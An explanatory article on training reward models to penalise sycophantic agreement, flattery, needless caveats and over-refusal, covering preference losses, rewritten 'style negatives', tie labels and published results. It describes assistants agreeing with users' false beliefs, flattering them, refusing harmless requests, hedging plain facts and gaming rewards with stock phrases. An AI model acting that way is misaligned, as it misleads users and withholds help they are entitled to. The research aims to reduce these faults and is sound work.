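# Training Reward Models Against Sycophantic, Flattering, Over-Hedged and Over-Refusing Answers

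## How reward models come to favour agreement, praise, caveats and refusals

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train language models. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model is trained on people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

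The judgments used to train a reward model are imperfect, and the model can learn from them to score an answer's manner as well as its substance. A language model trained with that reward model may then earn high scores by agreeing with users who are wrong, praising them, hedging plain facts or refusing harmless requests. One remedy is to deliberately write answers with one of these faults, label them as the worse choice and train the reward model on them.

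### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Most later work follows the method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from preference pairs drawn from these rankings, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model, called the policy at this stage, to earn high scores from the reward model on 31,000 further prompts. This step used no human labels, so the policy inherited the reward model's errors.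 The labels used to train the reward model were noisy, with two contractors agreeing on a pair about 73% of the time.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 95% when A leads by three. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

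Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order, which is 50% at a tie and under 5% when the preferred answer leads by three. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so the model can reduce the loss by scoring any feature highly if it is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

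Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. The second term, averaged over answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues included it to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. In the ideal solution the policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who proved under what conditions this reweighting increases agreement with false beliefs, write β for the inverse quantity, so that a large β in their work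 means strong optimisation.

A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model whose weights stay fixed and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N corresponds to stronger optimisation. Researchers often use best-of-N as a lower-compute substitute for a full reinforcement learning run.

### One question, five answers

Suppose a parent writes that sugar makes kids hyperactive and asks how much cake to allow at a birthday party. The belief is on a list of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compiled to test reward models. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

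| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Sugar does not make children hyperactive; the party itself is exciting enough. A slice or two of cake is fine. |
| Sycophantic agreement | You're right, sugar makes children hyperactive. Keep it to one small slice, well before bedtime. |
| Flattery | What a thoughtful question, and what a caring parent you are! Sugar does not make children hyperactive; the party itself is exciting enough. A slice or two of cake is fine. |
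| Needless caveats | I am not a doctor, and every child is different, but sugar does not generally appear to make children hyperactive. A slice or two of cake is probably fine, though you may wish to ask a professional first. |
| Over-refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't advise on children's diets. Please speak to a paediatrician. |

Sycophantic agreement means endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Flattery is praise of the user or the question that the content does not warrant. A needless caveat is a hedge or warning that reflects no real uncertainty or risk in the answer, and over-refusal means declining a request that deserved an answer. Agreement, praise, caveats and refusals are therefore faults only in some contexts. For example, advice to ask a doctor may be needless in a reply to a parent's question, but it would be the most useful sentence in the reply if the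 parent had mentioned that the child has diabetes.

The literature uses "sycophancy" more loosely, often for both agreement and flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an answer that praises an "insightful question" about the benefits of exercise, though the user has made no claim to agree with.

### What raters reward

The best-known evidence that preference data favour agreement comes from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two assistant answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more authoritative, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression then used these comparisons to predict the crowdworkers'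 choices. The regression is in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of 23 readable features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

No single feature changed a response's probability of winning a comparison by more than about 6%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although authoritativeness had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the probability. An effect of this size matters little in a single comparison, but it matters more when a policy can put the feature into every answer it writes.

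However, one weakness of the regression is that the GPT-4 question grouped together the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", whether right or wrong. When a vegetarian asks for recipes, an answer that matches the user's preference for vegetarian food is a good answer.

The test with the 266 misconceptions avoids this problem because the user is always wrong. Sharma and colleagues compared a persuasive agreeing answer with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the error. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The explained correction usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest group of misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions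 got harder. They were judging somebody else's conversation, so their mistakes probably had less to do with enjoying agreement than with the difficulty of telling whether a well-argued claim was true. The agreeing answers were also unusually strong because the researchers had picked each as the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, has since narrowed the claim about human data. It used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how far each answer endorsed it on a seven-step scale. The datasets were hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public website) and Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). The figures below give the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

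| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome everywhere. Raters favour agreement modestly, and often most strongly when the user is right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a large exception, which suggests that results depend a good deal on who votes and what instructions they are given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if agreement wins mostly because the users in the data are mostly right, a reward model can still learn the cruder rule that agreement is good.

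Current reward models behave as if they had learned something like this rule. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Across five reward models, four of them recent, the wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases.

Evidence on praise is more limited. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of "social" sycophancy, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Emotional validation resembles flattery but is often appropriate. The source of the labels may matter more. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose a sycophantic rewrite over a neutral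 one about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who use language models to label preferences may therefore train reward models that favour praise more strongly than human raters do.

### Why caveats and refusals can win

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors it might depend on. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their instructions to reward epistemic humility. Labelers may have rewarded hedging as a sign of humility, and the reward model learned to do the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, which could add to the effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague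 answers succeed because vague statements are harder to prove false, so a rater looking for errors finds fewer of them.

Reward models can also be biased against hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. A reward model may well overvalue boilerplate disclaimers while undervaluing honest doubt, in which case training it against caveats in general would make it undervalue honest doubt even more.

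Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers when comparing responses to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The cause was a lack of comparisons in which a refusal lost to a proper answer, which a reward model needs to learn when refusing is wrong. When safety data consist mainly of dangerous prompts, the refusal is the right choice in nearly every pair, and a reward model can fit the data by scoring all refusals highly.

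Sycophancy, at least, does not come only from preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three openly documented models through their training and measured each on three sycophancy tests. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account. In its tests, deference to a claim in the prompt was present before any fine-tuning, whereas dropping a stated answer because the user objects arose mostly afterwards. The reward model still matters, because one that firmly penalised sycophancy could train it out of the policy wherever it came from. Sharma and colleagues remarked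 that the training of Claude 2 had not done so.

### Negatives that differ in manner

The worse answer in a preference pair is called the negative. In ordinary preference data, the two answers differ in many ways at once, and the label does not show which difference determined the preference. A hard negative is one that the reward model finds difficult to rank below the better answer. Because of how the loss is calculated, hard negatives change the model most during training. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests reward models on the work of AI agents. For this reason, it was designed to use negatives that could not be identified by superficial cues such as length or formatting.

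A style negative is a synthetic negative made by rewriting an answer, usually with a language model, to add an unwanted manner while trying to keep the content fixed. The flattering answer about the birthday cake differs from the plain answer only in its praise, so the reward model can reduce its loss on that pair only by scoring the praise lower. Agreement and refusal fit the definition less neatly, because the agreeing answer asserts a falsehood and the refusal leaves the question unanswered. Developers still build such pairs. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, they applied refusal templates to safe prompts and used the results as rejected answers in reward-model training. How hard these negatives are depends on the reward model, and one that already scores flattery low will learn little from more flattering negatives.

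Training on style negatives changes the reward model's scores, but users see only what the policy writes after reinforcement learning. The policy can respond to a new penalty in ways that the test pairs didn't cover, so the scores alone don't show whether it will use these styles less or what else will change. The most likely side effect is overcorrection, where the penalty also discourages these styles when they are right, such as agreeing with a user who has the facts straight, warning about the diabetic child, or refusing a request that calls for refusal.

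## Writing the negatives: adding a style while keeping the content fixed

A reward model trained on style negatives can learn any difference between the better and worse answers, and the added style is rarely the only difference. A rewrite meant to add praise may also lengthen the answer, correct its spelling or drop a fact. How much the model learns about praise from the pair depends on how the rewriter produced the negative, which answer the developer pairs it with and how the developer labels the two.

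### From an ordinary pair to a style negative

Bharadwaj and colleagues used Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, to build negatives for five styles, including sycophancy. Their procedure is below, with a check that other researchers add at step 4.

1. Choose a prompt and an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues took an existing pair and worked on the rejected answer. The prompt limits what a rewriter can add: if the user has stated no belief, there is nothing to agree with, and an instruction to be agreeable can only produce praise. For their test pairs they therefore generated 100 questions that carry an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques.
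2. Check that the style is absent. They kept only pairs in which neither answer already had it, since a preferred answer that also flatters would blur the lesson. Their published labelling rules cover length, lists, jargon and vagueness, but not sycophancy.
3. Have a language model add the style. The instruction to GPT-4o was to make the answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without going "over the top".
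4. Check the result. The published pipeline has no such step for training pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit answers by fixed rules, for example replacing flattering phrases with neutral ones, and discard any edit that shares too few words with the original. The threshold is 55% for ordinary answers, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, and in code and mathematics every number must survive. Word overlap is a weak test of meaning, though, because deleting "not" from an answer barely changes it.
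5. Label the pair. The rewritten answer becomes the negative and the original preferred answer stays the better one. Bharadwaj and colleagues made 500 such pairs for sycophancy and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other styles. A fine-tuning baseline in *BiasReducer* (2026) mixes constructed pairs with the original preferences, so that the reward model doesn't train on artificial pairs alone.

### Why one rewrite confounds the comparison

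Suppose that a flattering rewrite scores higher than the original answer. The praise may be responsible, but so may anything else that the rewriter changed. Language models tidy text even when told to alter one thing only, and GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this by rewriting twice. (The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator.)

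Let y be a plain answer, y₁ the rewriter's version with praise added, and y₂ the rewriter's version of y₁ with the praise taken out again. The two ways of measuring the effect of praise are

one rewrite: r(y₁) − r(y)

two rewrites: r(y₁) − r(y₂)

The first difference mixes the effects of the praise and the tidying. In the second, both texts have been through the rewriter, so the tidying adds about the same amount to each score and cancels out. If an answer already contains praise, the rewriter first removes it and then puts it back.

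To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) puts the vowel's effect at −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) puts it at zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

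They also proved that the double rewrite gives the right average under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the style, and their effect on the score must simply add to the style's own effect. The first condition is hard to meet for praise, because adding praise lengthens an answer and removing it shortens the answer. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will therefore still appear to reward praise. There is also no objective standard for the quality of the rewrites, and Reber and colleagues judged theirs by reading them.

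Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE for their test pairs but not for training. Each training negative was a single GPT-4o rewrite, paired with a preferred answer that had not been through GPT-4o. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for a reward model's biases and then trains against them, also rewrites only the rejected answer, making minimal changes to inject the bias. In both cases the reward model could reduce its loss by scoring the rewriter's habits lower, such as tidy spelling, and learn less about the style itself. This effect is inferred from the design, not measured, but the developer can guard against it cheaply by passing the preferred answer through the same rewriter with an instruction to keep its manner plain. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

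### Whether the content can stay fixed

All of this assumes that a rewriter could, in principle, add the style without changing the content, which is true of some styles but not others. The plain answer to the birthday-cake question contains one claim, that sugar does not make children hyperactive, and one piece of advice, that a slice or two is fine.

| Style | Change to the plain answer | Claim about sugar | Advice on cake |
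|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Begin with "What a caring parent you are!" | Kept | Kept |
| Needless caveat, appended | End with "Every child is different, so consider asking a professional." | Kept | Kept, with more advice added |
| Needless caveat, worked in | Change "does not" to "may not always" | Weakened | Kept |
| Sympathy without agreement | Begin with "I can see why it looks that way." | Kept | Kept |
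| Agreement, added | Begin with "You're right, sugar does that." | Asserted, then denied | Kept |
| Agreement, carried through | Replace with "You're right, so keep it to one small slice." | Reversed | Changed |
| Over-refusal | Replace with "I can't advise on children's diets." | Removed | Removed |

A writer can add praise or a separate caveat before or after an answer without changing its content. But a hedge inside a sentence changes the strength of the claim, which is part of the content.

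Agreement with a false belief can't be added as a style while the content stays fixed. If the rewriter adds it to an unchanged answer, the answer contradicts itself, and if the rewriter changes the rest to match, the answer is false. The reward model can score either answer low for that flaw alone, without learning anything about deference to users. A rewriter told to validate the user may also produce the sympathetic opening in the table, which doesn't endorse any claim. Labelling that answer worse would train the reward model to penalize ordinary courtesy.

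Fein and colleagues built pairs of replies in which agreement doesn't depend on phrasing. Each prompt contains a question followed by "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer. One reply gives that answer and the other gives a different one. Neither contains "you're right" or any praise, so a reply agrees with the user only by matching the suggestion. They used these pairs to locate agreement inside the reward model, but a developer could also use the construction to make better negatives, by holding the two answers fixed and varying the prompt. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer higher when the user offers no opinion and the wrong answer higher when the user suggests it. The model evidently has the information to rank the pair correctly, so only the suggestion can explain the reversal. Negatives collected from such cases would train the model mostly against deference, and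 less on facts it lacks.

A refusal removes everything that the plain answer contained. That missing content is why an unwarranted refusal is bad, so the removal is less of a defect than it looks. But you can't tell from the pair whether the reward model penalizes the refusal itself or just any answer that is short or off the point. Content can stay fixed only between two refusals, such as a brief one and one that lectures the user.

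### Which two answers to put in a pair

Even with perfect rewriting, it matters which answer the styled one is compared with. The most direct design pairs an answer with a copy that adds only the style. Bharadwaj et al. and *RewardExplainer* instead pair a better answer with a worse one that has the style added. A developer can also label two answers as a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore the differences between them.

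The Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much each design teaches. For an ordinary pair, the pull on the scores is proportional to

weight = 1 − sigmoid(margin)

where the margin is the score of the intended winner minus the score of the intended loser. Suppose a reward model gives praise a bonus of 0.5, and scores a certain better answer 2.5 points above a worse one when neither contains praise.

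| Intended winner | Intended loser | Margin | Weight | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Same answer plus praise | −0.5 | 0.62 | A lower score for praise |
| Better answer | Worse answer plus praise | +2.0 | 0.12 | A lower score for praise, or a wider gap in quality |
| Better answer plus praise | Worse answer | +3.0 | 0.05 | A higher score for praise, or a wider gap in quality |
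| None (tie) | Answer and same answer plus praise | 0.5 apart | 0.12 | A score of zero for praise |

The bonus for praise is the same in every row. In the first row, the reward model ranks the pair wrongly by 0.5, and the weight is 0.62. In the second, it already ranks the pair correctly by 2, and the weight is 1 − sigmoid(2), or about 0.12, roughly a fifth as much. Much of that smaller update may also go into separating good content from bad. The formula therefore seems to imply that a reward model can learn little about style from pairs that also differ in quality. This inference is weaker when the reward model can barely tell which answer is better, because the margin is then small. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues did use pairs of this kind to lower their reward models' average preference for the added styles.

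A good reason to add the style to an answer that is already worse is that the label is safer. If a rewrite makes a worse answer a little warmer, the better answer should probably still be preferred. When the two answers differ only in added praise, the label depends entirely on the developer's view that the praise is a fault, which human raters often don't share.

Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on training with pairs that differ in quality. They neutralised the surface of preferred answers by removing headings, filler and flattering phrases, and left the rejected answers unchanged. Adding these edited pairs to the training loss lowered average accuracy on three reward-model benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% with a higher weight on those pairs. Using the edits as probes worked better: if neutralising an answer changed the margin a lot, they reduced the weight of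 the original pair, to no less than a tenth of its normal value. The differences are small, and the benchmarks measure general accuracy, not resistance to flattery.

The weights in the table leave out one factor, which works against near-identical pairs. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that the size of an update depends on the weight multiplied by the distance between the two answers in the reward model's internal representation. For the final layer, which turns that representation into a score, the relation is exact:

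size of update = (1 − sigmoid(margin)) × distance

An answer and its flattering copy probably lie close together. If the better and worse answers lie more than about five times as far apart as that, their pair produces the larger update despite its smaller weight, although much of that update may concern quality. To correct for distance, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between its two answers, measured relative to a running average. On ordinary preference data, this raised accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models choose the better answer. Many pairs in that part differ by a single mistake. The same method would be natural to try with style negatives.

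### Labelling a tie

A direct style negative has no natural stopping point. However low the reward model already scores praise, scoring it lower still reduces the loss a little. A tie does have one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use ties in a method called Crome, with the loss

tie loss = −½ · [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when d is zero and rises equally in both directions.

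For each question, Crome has a language model list five qualities a good answer should have, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The model then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one of these qualities, or the preferred answer to worsen one. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version as preferred. Srivastava and colleagues call this causal augmentation.

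These rewrites also change the style, so the method adds neutral augmentation. It takes two answers to one question, places both under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, two summaries of the themes in a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about how two computer cabling standards differ. Neither summary answers the question, so the reward model should not score one higher for its style. This step doesn't require a list of styles or a rewriter that reliably preserves meaning. Ties made this way gave higher accuracy on RewardBench than ties between paraphrases of the same answer, and about five points more than RRM, an earlier augmentation method.

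Before training, Crome discards easy pairs. A reward model trained on the original data scores each new pair, and Crome keeps the pair only if the predicted probability differs from the label by more than 0.2. For an ordinary pair, this error equals the weight in the table above, so the filter would drop the pair with weight 0.12 and keep the one with 0.62. Filtering cut the data from about 21 times the size of the original set to about 3.5 times.

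A reward model should give an answer the same score with or without a harmless style. This may be too weak for flattery, because a policy could then flatter in every answer without losing reward. It would be wrong for agreement with a false belief, where the causal pairs that make an answer less accurate are closer to what is needed.

Another way to limit the penalty, suggested by the third row of the table, is to include pairs in which a better answer with praise is preferred to a worse answer without it. If the training set holds equal numbers of these and of direct style negatives, and the quality gap stays at 2.5 points, the loss is lowest when praise lowers the score by 1.25 points, half the gap. Flattery then counts against an answer but doesn't outweigh a large difference in substance. This result comes from arithmetic on an idealised model, not from an experiment.

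### Varying length and content separately

Researchers have carried out a two-sided design of this kind for length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then produced two sets of variants:

- With content fixed and length varied, by adding or deleting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, and paraphrasing.
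- With length fixed and content varied, by removing details, substituting information or changing facts.

To check length, Kim and colleagues sorted answers into five bins by word-piece count and treated answers in the same bin as equally long. To check content, they trained a classifier to judge whether two texts had the same meaning. The filter kept about 99% of the roughly 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed pairs, so either the rewriting was very good or the classifier was lenient.

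Kim and colleagues next looked for pairs in which length had decided the reward model's preference. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They replaced A with A′, which keeps A's content at B's length, and checked whether the preference reversed. They made several such replacements for both answers and classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of the replacements reversed the preference, which happened in 47% of pairs. For those pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer B to A′ and A to A″, a version of A with worse content and the same length. The second kind of pair keeps the model from simply learning that short answers are good.

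One weakness is that a reward model, not a person, judged B better than A′ in the first kind of pair, because Kim and colleagues had set aside the original preference labels.

After full fine-tuning on 412,000 such pairs, a reward model's accuracy on comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer rose from 25% to 49%. The model no longer strongly favored longer answers, but it did no better than guessing. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, left accuracy at 25%. The effect was clearer when Kim and colleagues trained a policy with the corrected reward model. Its answers were about half as long as those from a policy trained with the uncorrected one, and its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 19% to 37%.

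The same design would also work for flattery and appended caveats. For flattery, one set of pairs would vary the praise around a fixed answer, and the other would pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is equally flattering. The design would not work for agreement with a false belief, because changing the style would also change the content.

### What the reward model can learn instead

Exaggeration is the easiest fault to notice. The sycophantic sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues print includes the phrase "how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes", although they had included an instruction not to overdo it. A reward model that learns to reject praise this crude may still accept a subtle compliment.

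The two answers in the same sample also differ in length and evidence. As printed, the plain one has nine words and mentions research, while the flattering one has 24 and doesn't. The reward model could score the flattering answer lower for its length or missing evidence rather than its flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriter to keep the two versions roughly the same length when adding vagueness, but not when adding sycophancy.

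Changed facts are harder to catch, because a rewriter can introduce them while following a harmless instruction. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which a language model was told to make an answer about global warming less concise. The original stated that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The longer version keeps this sentence but then contradicts it by saying that sunlight "is reflected back" once the trees are gone. A reward model trained on that pair is trained against contradiction as well as padding. Adding one style can also introduce another. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample for length, the plain statement that exercise improves health became a statement about what individuals "may experience", so a negative meant to discourage length would also discourage hedging.

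*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a surface form of sycophancy in which models insert phrases such as "you're right that" whatever the content. If every negative opens with the same stock phrase, the reward model can learn that phrase and miss the same behaviour when it is worded differently. Templated refusals carry the same risk.

In an experiment in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), the sentence "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a reward model would fit these data best by adding log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, to the score of an answer that opened with the sentence. The experiment then measured sycophancy by checking the policy's answers for the same sentence, so it would not have counted agreement in other words.

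The phrase added to create a style negative usually appears only in losing answers. When it does, the best-fitting penalty for the phrase is infinite, and only the length of training and the limits of the model restrict how large the learned penalty gets. Varying the wording makes it harder for the reward model to rely on one phrase, but it doesn't limit the size of the penalty. Limiting the penalty requires some training pairs in which the better answer contains the phrase, such as pairs where the user is right.

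## What the negatives do to the reward model's scores

Training on style negatives clearly lowers a reward model's preference for some styles, such as vagueness and technical jargon. The most direct test found no clear effect on the preference for agreement with the user. In that test, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how often reward models and people chose a styled answer over a plain one, then trained the models on style negatives and measured the models' choices again.

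### How the study measured a preference for a style

The study covered four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, built on the open Gemma and Llama language models and all developed using the Skywork preference pairs. It also covered three commercial language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which read two answers and name the better one. The study used 100 prompts for each of five styles: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each prompt came with a plain answer and a styled one, both passed through the rewriter. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided.

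For pair i, let m_i be 1 if the reward model scores the styled answer higher and 0 otherwise. Let h_i be 1 if the human majority prefers the styled answer and 0 otherwise. With N pairs, the two measures are

skew = (1/N) · Σ m_i

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |m_i − h_i|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the styled answer, and miscalibration is the share in which its preference differs from the human majority's. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if the human majority and the model each prefer the styled answer in 50 of 100 pairs, miscalibration could be anywhere from 0%, if they are the same 50 pairs, to 100%, if none of them overlap.

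On sycophancy, the reward models chose agreeable answers about as often as people did before any extra training, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of pairs. The judges chose agreeable answers much more often, on about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with pairs of answers that were identical except for an affirmative tone. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the affirmative version in 89% of pairs, and Skywork-Critic, an open model that also writes out its verdicts, preferred it in 85%. Three reward models that output a score preferred it in 28.5% to 59.5% of pairs. A given reward model may therefore not have a bias found in language-model judges, and a developer should measure the bias before training against it.

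### What changed after training

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained each reward model on the negatives for one style at a time, such as the 500 for sycophancy. The fine-tuning was light, adjusting only a small set of added weights over three passes through the data. Averaged over the five styles, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results for each style varied widely (changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets):

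| Style | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all of the average improvement. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% and skew fell, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

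The sycophancy test was too small to rule out either a useful effect or a harmful one. People reached a clear verdict on only 85 of the 100 pairs. With the kind of interval that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, it would take about 300 pairs to distinguish a change of 7.9 points from zero, and about 1,300 for a change of 3.8 points. Their formula treats the scores before and after training as separate samples, but both sets come from the same pairs, so a paired comparison would probably have been more sensitive.

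The vagueness result is much stronger statistically, but three of the researchers judged its pairs themselves because the prompts were mostly questions about language-technology research. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the other four styles.

### Why miscalibration didn't improve for sycophancy

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise in miscalibration to overcorrection. The reward models already chose agreeable answers less often than people did, so a further penalty moved them further from the human rate. The researchers give a similar explanation for list structure, where the reward models had initially matched people.

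There may be a simpler reason. Suppose that training switches the reward model's choice from the styled answer to the plain one in some pairs, and that these pairs are typical of the whole set. Let h be the share of pairs in which people prefer the styled answer. Each switch then removes a disagreement with probability 1 − h and creates one with probability h, which gives

change in miscalibration ≈ change in skew × (1 − 2h)

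The formula can be checked against the four styles for which the human rate is known at least roughly:

| Style | Human preference for the styled answer | Predicted change in miscalibration | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 21% | −15.0 | −17.0 |
| Length | 34% | −5.0 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | 0 | +3.8 |
| Structure | About 90% | +8 | +4.7 |

The predictions fall well within the measured intervals. If this account is right, a uniform penalty reduces miscalibration only for styles that people usually dislike. People were split on agreeable answers, so a reward model would have to learn which ones they liked in order to match their preferences better. It couldn't learn that from the 500 negatives, because the agreeable answer lost in every pair.

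It is also doubtful whether the human verdicts on sycophancy contained much to learn. The study's measure of agreement between annotators counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The average for sycophancy was 74.1%, while three people tossing coins would average 75%. For vagueness it was 85.7%. If the majority verdicts really were coin tosses, every reward model would have an expected miscalibration of 50%, whatever it preferred. The measured values of 40.6% and 44.4% aren't far below that. So the sycophancy result may reveal more about the lack of a shared human preference than about the training method. (It is also debatable whether a reward model should match the human rate at all.)

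Reward models can be overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested several recent models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. On school maths problems, these models picked the correct solution over an incorrect one less often when the correct solution was wordy. An older reward model, trained without that curation, had the opposite bias.

### What the opinion prompts leave out

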